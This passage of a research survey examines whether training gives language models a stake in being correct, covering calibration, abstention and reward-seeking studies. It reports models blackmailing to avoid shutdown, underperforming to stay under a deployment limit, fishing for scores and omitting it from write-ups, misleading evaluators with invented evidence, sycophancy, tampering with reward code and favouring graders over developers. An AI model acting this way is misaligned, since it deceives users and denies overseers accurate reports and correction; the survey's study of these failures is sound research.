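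They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half from a version of HotpotQA with some evidence missing. On eight test sets, the model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL's fixed penalty, with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards or with the earlier method behaved almost the same at every target. When told to answer everything, the new model was nearly as accurate as one given ordinary training, with 57.4% right compared with 58.2%.

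The model also responded to small changes in the target. On competition maths problems, it abstained steadily more often as He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01. The trend continued up to 0.95, although training had covered targets only up to 0.90. At lower targets, the model withheld many wrong answers while still giving nearly all of the right ones.

The model did much worse on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. A model that was always wrong would have fallen short by 45. Even across all eight sets, its accuracy of 81% was well below the highest target of 90%. The model had learned to be more cautious when given a higher target, but not to recognise when it lacked a fact.

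The division in GRPO can't explain every weak result. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on MATH with a different penalty in each prompt, using a variant of the algorithm that omits the division. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 for models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better, so the model trained on varying penalties seems to have treated the changes partly as noise. Training may have been too short, since it stopped at 150 steps, whereas the model trained by He and colleagues began to treat the highest target differently only around the middle of a run of nearly 600. The prompts also differed, since Mohamadi and colleagues stated points and He and colleagues stated a minimum confidence.

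### Sensitivity to stakes or obedience?

The prompt used by He and colleagues tells the model to answer only if its confidence is at least some threshold, such as 0.9, and never mentions a penalty for wrong answers. A sceptic can reasonably say that the model has learned to follow an instruction about caution, much as it might follow an instruction to write shorter sentences, and is not responding to stakes.

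But during training, a higher target did mean a larger penalty for wrong answers relative to the reward for right ones. An apprentice might similarly learn what "make sure" means if her foreman gets angrier about mistakes after saying it. She would be following an instruction, but she would have learned its meaning from the consequences of her mistakes.

The trained model answers a question about a drug dose more cautiously only if someone has already judged the potential harm, decided that the answer calls for 0.9 confidence, and written that in the prompt. A weather forecaster judges for herself that a gale warning needs more care than a picnic forecast.

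Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by replacing the target of 0.9 with the equivalent penalty of 9 points, which the model has never seen, or by leaving out the number and saying that a nurse will give the dose tonight. If the model had learned something general about errors with serious consequences, it should decline more questions in both cases. Researchers could also set a low target for a dangerous question and see whether the model objects.

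Moon's results suggest that what a model learns can be tied closely to the wording of the prompt. He trained OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, to choose correctly between answering and abstaining at two thresholds. It didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it lost its habit of abstaining when he added one line to the prompt. Training on four thresholds made it answer less as the threshold rose, but it still often broke the rule.

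People, too, can follow instructions and be sensitive to the stakes at the same time. A nurse who double-checks certain drugs because they are on her hospital's list is following an instruction, and her care is real and well directed. She shows her own sense of the stakes when she also checks a dangerous drug that is missing from the list.

### Stakes that nobody states

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to that test on recent models. It has 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for error. To set the penalties, language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and people checked a sample. Half of the questions have no definite answer because they rest on a false premise or leave something out, so the right response is to decline or ask for more information.

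A model loses 2 points for declining an answerable question, since the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If it also loses 2 points for an error, it does best to answer however unsure it is. If it loses 20 points for an error, it should answer only when it is at least 86% confident.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, including some released in 2026, and found that more accurate models didn't reliably make better decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best overall score, answering 62% of the answerable questions correctly and declining 92% of those it should have declined. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in low-stakes fields and better in high-stakes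 ones.

That pattern could reflect either sensitivity to stakes or general caution. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a definite answer to 43% of all the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol to 67%, and a model that declines more questions overall will also avoid more of the harmful errors. Researchers would need pairs of equally difficult questions that differ only in the harm a mistake would do to tell the two explanations apart.

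More reasoning didn't make the models more careful either. When Lei and colleagues turned GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning up to its high setting, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly (77%, up from 61%) but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones (63%, down from 79%).

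## What the training leaves inside the model

Rewarding a model for accuracy and honest confidence can change it in several ways. It might acquire a general concern with being right, which would affect how it handles any subject or task. It might learn to detect its own uncertainty and report it. Or it might pick up habits limited to particular subjects, such as stating low confidence on organic chemistry because it did badly on that subject in training. All of these can produce the same answers with the same confidence on the training questions. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the model on questions very different from those in training or examine its internal activity.

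### Ten models that learned to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did both with ten open models. (Metacognition means judging what one knows.) They trained each model to predict its chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before it answered. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and each had four or ten options. The test questions came from topics left out of training, so a model trained on other branches of medicine might face questions on ophthalmology.

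The multiple-choice format gave them two exact measurements for every question. The first is the model's accuracy, the probability it gives to the right option. The second is its *output consistency*, or how far it concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one option.

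The training penalised the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy. The best prediction was therefore the same as under the Brier score, but the algorithm corrected the prediction directly, without reinforcement learning.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had risen for every model and every set of questions. Some of the rise may come from a change in measurement, because the untrained models wrote down a number, whereas Yax and colleagues used a linear probe to read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity. The trained networks could no longer answer questions, only predict their accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which signals such training can find in a model than about how a trained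 assistant would behave.

They then asked what the trained confidence was following. The correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show two different patterns.

| Subject of training and test | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model's confidence matched the consistency of its answers more closely than their accuracy, even though training had rewarded it only for predicting whether its answers were correct. Most of the models showed the same pattern on science questions. Confidence matched accuracy more closely than consistency only in arithmetic.

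Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. When they gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency there too. In models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency in every subject tested. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like those in training, though the trend was noisy.

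The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. When Yax and colleagues placed the probe halfway through the network, the ability to track consistency remained, but the ability to track accuracy mostly disappeared. They compare tracking consistency to introspection, because the model reads something about its own state, and tracking accuracy to what an outside observer learns by watching which sums the model gets wrong.

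This is evidence that the models have a measure of consistency that works on many subjects, along with knowledge of their past performance on particular ones. That measure may also help explain why RLCR roughly halved calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, since it would carry over to them. But these models were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, and longer reasoning might give a model other ways to detect a mistake.

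### A question the model reliably gets wrong

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when a model firmly holds a false belief. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 94% and each of the others 2%. Its consistency is 0.79 whether or not the most probable option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.94 if that option is correct and 0.02 if it is wrong.

Now suppose that favourites this strong are right four times out of five. A model that can see only its consistency minimises its average penalty by predicting

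0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.76

in both cases. It should therefore report 76% confidence on a question that it will almost certainly get wrong. The penalty on that question is large, about 0.54, but any other report would cost more on average over the whole group. A proper scoring rule rewards the best use of the information a model has, and here the information is missing.

Qwen3.5-9B behaved much like this on medical questions. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. To predict 2%, it would have had to recognise that the answer it chose was wrong, and a model that can do that can usually choose a different answer.

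Other studies suggest such errors are common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between agreement among a model's repeated answers and the correctness of the majority answer, in 12 combinations of model and test. It was always positive but never above 0.6. In one set of results, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

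A model's stated confidence can be more informative than this kind of agreement. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models without training them to report confidence. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with about 78% for agreement among three further answers. These figures are rough because the two models made only 17 errors in total. In six of the 17, all three further answers supported the mistake.

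Stated confidence can also reflect little more than which model is answering. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging from written answers which author was seventeen. Claude Fable 5 was very slightly more confident when it was right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to its average of 88 out of 100 whatever it was judging. Stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had made a judgement than to whether the judgement was correct.

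People have the same difficulty with firmly held mistakes. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) where people's confidence in what they had seen tracked their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. A person who feels certain gets no inner warning that she is wrong. But if a mistake would be serious enough, she may check anyway, as a surgeon confirms which knee to operate on even when she has no doubt. Her stake in being correct makes her look for outside evidence. Training a model to report its confidence accurately gives it no reason to do that.

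### Signals of knowing and not knowing

A model might also contain a useful signal of uncertainty without acting on it, as the gap between confidence and decisions in the previous section suggests. To find out whether a model uses the signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) breaks down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, and other features suppress this default so that the model answers. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default stays on and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially suppressed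 the default, the model named a sport for Batkin.

The same mechanism can explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model had little information about his papers. The circuit detects something closer to familiarity with a person's name than to knowledge of the answer.

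In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured how much such signals affect abstention. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and required GPT-4o to answer all of them. They calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave the options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer.

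GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty, their wording or how easily a search could find relevant information did. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence made the model about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

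But it didn't choose very well. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. Yet its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. Confidence influenced its decision to answer, but it would have chosen better by using a simple confidence cutoff.

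To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They recorded its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not. It had answered all 50 correctly. The difference between the two averages gave them a pattern for "more confident", which they added or subtracted while the model worked on new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, although the model answered nearly three times as many.

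The change is impressively large, but the method is partly circular. Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions into confident and unconfident ones by subtracting the probability of the abstain option from that of the best answer, so the pattern they added may partly be a direct push for or against abstaining. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of the abstain option, which largely determines whether the model abstains. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention and is closely tied to confidence, but it doesn't cleanly separate a belief about being right from a readiness to answer.

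They also asked the models, in a separate step, to state their confidence in words. Their stated confidence was worse than the calculated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict when each model would abstain. So a model's stated confidence has some connection with what it does, beyond what the probabilities of its answers explain.

None of this required a special reward for calibration, since these were ordinary released models. A developer who adds such a reward is probably strengthening or redirecting signals already in the model. The link between these signals and behaviour can still depend on the wording of the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, which said to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, made little difference to Gemma. Of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, 13 made Gemma abstain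 on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

### Does reward become something the model pursues?

We can't infer what a model is trying to achieve, if anything, from a gauge of uncertainty. Training on scores might make it pursue the score, which would give it something like a stake in the score rather than in the truth.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner's example is an agent trained to eat pizza that would skip the pizza and take the reward. The equivalent for a model trained on factual questions would be to prefer a false answer that the grader marks right over a true one that the grader marks wrong.

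Turner argued that ordinary training won't automatically produce such an agent, because the algorithm can strengthen whatever led a model to the right date even if the model never thought about the score. A later note limits the claim to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust an agent directly according to how well its own actions scored. GRPO is one of these methods, so the argument covers most of the training experiments described so far.

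A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, contrasts this with the view of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that plan, such as MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict future rewards and searches for the moves with the best predicted outcome. Reward has a role in its decisions that it doesn't have in a model that simply outputs the next word.

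Language models might still come to pursue reward by another route. When the grader accepts only what is true, a model that works out what the grader will accept scores as well as one that works out what is true, and it scores better when the grader's judgment and the truth differ. The training algorithm can only strengthen reasoning that already occurs, but language models were trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward. An agent that starts training without these concepts would have to acquire them first.

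In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested for direct reward-seeking and found very little. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming a score, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model altered the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This favours Turner's view, although a model could also pursue reward without tampering, by giving the answers it expects to score well.

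Many cases of models gaming their training fit either account. When Cursor's Composer learned to send malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, it might have been avoiding a bad score, or training might have left in place a habit that never lowered its score. Written reasoning doesn't show which account is right either, because a model that writes "to get a high reward" may mean only "to do this well", or may be repeating how people write about AI.

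That kind of evidence is also becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

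Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use a method like this to test whether a reward for accuracy also makes a model reason more often about its grader, and which training questions are responsible. They could then rely on evidence from a particular run instead of arguments about what reward must do.

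Neither side of the dispute gives much reason to think that training produces a stake in being correct. If Turner is right, rewarding true answers leaves a model with habits that tend to produce true answers, which may or may not amount to a concern with truth. If a model does pursue reward, it has a reason to be correct only while correct answers are rewarded.

### How far a trained disposition can carry

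Even if training gave a model a concern with being right on the questions it was trained on, that concern might not extend to other questions. The best evidence on how widely a trained disposition can spread comes from experiments on ethical behaviour, which Anthropic has studied in more detail than concern for factual accuracy.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant was more likely to explain its reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as many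 of these examples, it fell to about 1%.

The next dataset was less similar to the test. In it, the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice. Training on it produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

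Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in another experiment, even though the documents and stories didn't describe the test scenarios. In smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey is less hopeful about alignment training, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, which come from the same company seven months apart, partly agree, because Kutasov and colleagues also found narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in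 the story had a name other than Claude. Training can therefore generalize widely, but whether it does seems to depend on what the training material contains, and developers can't assume it will.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) offers an economic model of why this might be. An agent does what it was trained to do in some situations and follows its own preferences in the rest. Training shifts those preferences, partly because the agent adjusts them to fit what it now has to do. If only a few patterns of preference are possible, a correction in one situation spreads to others. If any pattern is possible, the agent can adjust its preferences for the trained situations alone, and Gao and Wolitzky show that carry-over to other situations then has no value to the trainer.

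When trained behaviour can carry over to other situations, the trainer does best to demand more in training than she really wants, so that behaviour elsewhere ends up closer to the target. A developer might try this by punishing overconfidence in training more harshly than its actual harm justifies. The experiments with heavy error penalties suggest that this strategy has a limit, since some models stopped answering altogether.

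Most of the rewards for calibration described so far resemble the first dataset that Kutasov and colleagues tried, because they correct the model's behaviour on questions like those in the test without giving reasons. Researchers could follow the advice dataset more closely by training a model to explain to users why they shouldn't present a doubtful claim as certain. They could then give the model a long programming task and check whether it flags its own doubtful claims as it works, without being asked for its confidence.

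## How a model can score well without being right

Training meant to reward correct answers actually rewards answers that a grader marks correct. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests, and all of these make mistakes. A model can therefore raise its score by getting more answers right or by getting more wrong answers accepted. If the grader favors confident prose, for example, the model can score higher by writing more confidently, even if it is right no more often.

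### Why a stronger incentive can make things worse

Suppose a user holds a false belief. Half of a model's possible replies correct it and half agree with it. The grader gives every correction 1 point and most agreeing replies 0, but one in ten agreeing replies is so persuasive that it gets 3. Corrections average 1 point and agreeing replies average 0.3, so the grader looks reasonably sound. Now suppose a developer generates several replies each time and keeps the one with the highest score.

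| Replies to choose from | Chance that the chosen reply agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

When the developer chooses from four replies, the choice is usually a correction, so mild selection makes the replies more truthful. Strong selection makes them much less truthful, because a set of 64 nearly always includes a persuasive falsehood that outscores every correction.

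In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove general results of this kind, both for choosing among replies and for training. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. In an idealised version of training, the algorithm multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Sycophancy increases if this factor is larger on average for agreeing replies than for corrections. Because the exponential grows quickly, a few false replies with very high rewards can outweigh many corrections with moderate rewards.

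Training of this kind amplifies a bias already in the reward. It has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to people who prefer replies that agree with them. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was.

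### Persuading the judge

Developers often train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

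The researchers trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One version of the reward was based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies, and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. They also trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

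| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, but the wrong answers now came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The faulty programs were harder to read, and they often passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write.

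Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the comparison is good evidence that the fallible grading caused the problem.

A model that makes more false claims may have become confused about the truth, or it may have stopped reporting what it can still work out. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted, told that the product lacked it, or given no information about it. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present in 84.5% of the cases where it had no information,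 up from 20.9%. When it had been told that the feature was missing, it still claimed that the product had it 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%. Across all three conditions, the share of accurate claims fell from about 71% to 44%.

To find out what the model "believed", Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and read off its probabilities. They concluded that it had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. They measure this indifference with an index,

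1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A sincere speaker scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because his claims also depend on what he believes. A speaker who says the same thing whatever he believes scores near 1, and that is roughly how someone with no stake in being correct would speak.

Sycophancy has also affected a widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became too flattering to be reliable.

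### Overstated results

More capable models can mislead people about much harder work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique achieved no improvement.

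Both models nevertheless reported success. When they got stuck, they reran almost identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even though nothing has improved. The models' written reasoning shows that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' techniques at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

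Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. But the models had already written down the facts that would have corrected their write-ups, so the errors weren't simply due to missing information. A researcher with a stake in being correct would have reported the reruns, or at least worried that someone would find them.

How much a model gains by cheating depends on how the scorer treats it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Training with the more lenient scoring would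 have rewarded the cheating.

### Does the model aim at the grader?

All this could come from habits that happened to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader to test whether training can also make a model pursue the reward itself.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy is more likely than the other to use the style its graders supposedly reward, the model is following the grader's preference over the developer's. A single set of documents couldn't show this, because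 training on text about a style might by itself make a model use it more.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between other authorities, such as users and the developer, the difference stayed near zero.

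They then did the same with honesty. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other learned the opposite. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned that graders reward than the early version's did.

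A check of the method used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its graders. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for this model and 33 for the ordinary model.

This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than a model's written remarks about graders, because it shows that changing the belief changes the behaviour. But it comes from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so a released model may behave differently. A loop style also can't be true or false. To test a factual claim, researchers could use the same method to teach one copy that graders accept a popular misconception and another that they reject it, then ask both about the subject.

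### Moving the outcome

Scoring forecasts against real events removes the need for a judge's opinion, but proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

The formula for the expected Brier score, with q the announced probability and p the true one, shows why the assumption matters:

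(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Honesty reduces the first term to zero. If p depends on q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run becomes

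p = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

They call a forecast honest if it is still accurate after readers react to it. Here the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table also includes the two most extreme forecasts and gives every forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
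| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly dishonest, since the bank still has about a 5% chance of escaping. It is also disastrous for the bank, which would have had a 90% chance of escaping if the AI had honestly forecast a 10% chance of a run.

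For any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a case where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In simple simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

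They also find a partial remedy for yes-or-no events. If the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to honesty as the designer likes. But the rule then has to penalize the same small error enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can bring the best-scoring report that close to honesty for events with three or more outcomes. Even for the bank, such a rule would give the AI a reason to prefer one honest forecast over another.

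A more practical remedy is to change the training. The developer measures how likely a run is after the current forecast, moves the forecast towards that probability while treating it as fixed, and repeats. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Both final forecasts match the probability of a run, and the AI is never rewarded for pushing the bank towards failure, although the starting forecast can still determine whether the bank fails.

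Other approaches change what the forecaster is scored on. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the scoring so that manipulation no longer improves the forecaster's score. A developer can also ask for forecasts about situations the forecast can't affect, for example by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads before the event.

Most of the forecasting models described earlier trained on questions that were already settled, so their forecasts could not change the outcomes. The problem would become more serious if developers rewarded a widely read model for forecasts about open questions.

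### Confessions

A developer can try to make a model report the faults that a grader misses. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is told to write a *confession*, in which it lists everything the answer should have done, judges whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

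In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so it doesn't show how often the model confesses when it misbehaves. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge therefore became worse at detecting faulty answers as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

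*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains how the same judge could reward faking in a solution but honesty in a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking gets more reward on average. In its confession, the model might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge by denying the fake. But the model can easily point to the fake, and the judge can easily check it. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty gets more reward on average.

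The argument depends on the judge having a decent chance of catching a false denial. Suppose the judge would notice a subtle fault only 2% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark it as inaccurate 10% of the time. The model then scores better by leaving the fault out. Confessions should therefore work better for blatant faults than for subtle ones, which people have the most trouble finding themselves.

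But most of the failures OpenAI found happened because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A confession can't reveal an error that the model doesn't recognise, such as a firmly held false belief. In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training usually made the model more explicit about its faults, but on one test the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had been told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. It admitted giving wrong answers, but often didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

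Models can also confess to faults they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B claimed to have each of four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including a habit of inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. Since ordinary models sometimes invent citations, that confession may be partly true. But *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a detailed confession to troubling goals from a model that had learned from a harmless one, and confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question. These models had not had OpenAI's training, which penalises false confessions, but their behaviour shows why someone still has to check a confession against the answer.

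The method resembles immunity for witnesses. A witness who took part in a crime may keep quiet if her testimony could convict her. Prosecutors can promise not to use it against her, giving up a punishment to learn what happened. Immunity usually helps them convict someone else, but here the model is the only wrongdoer, and it keeps any reward its wrongdoing earned. Barak and colleagues compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a caller can turn herself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime.

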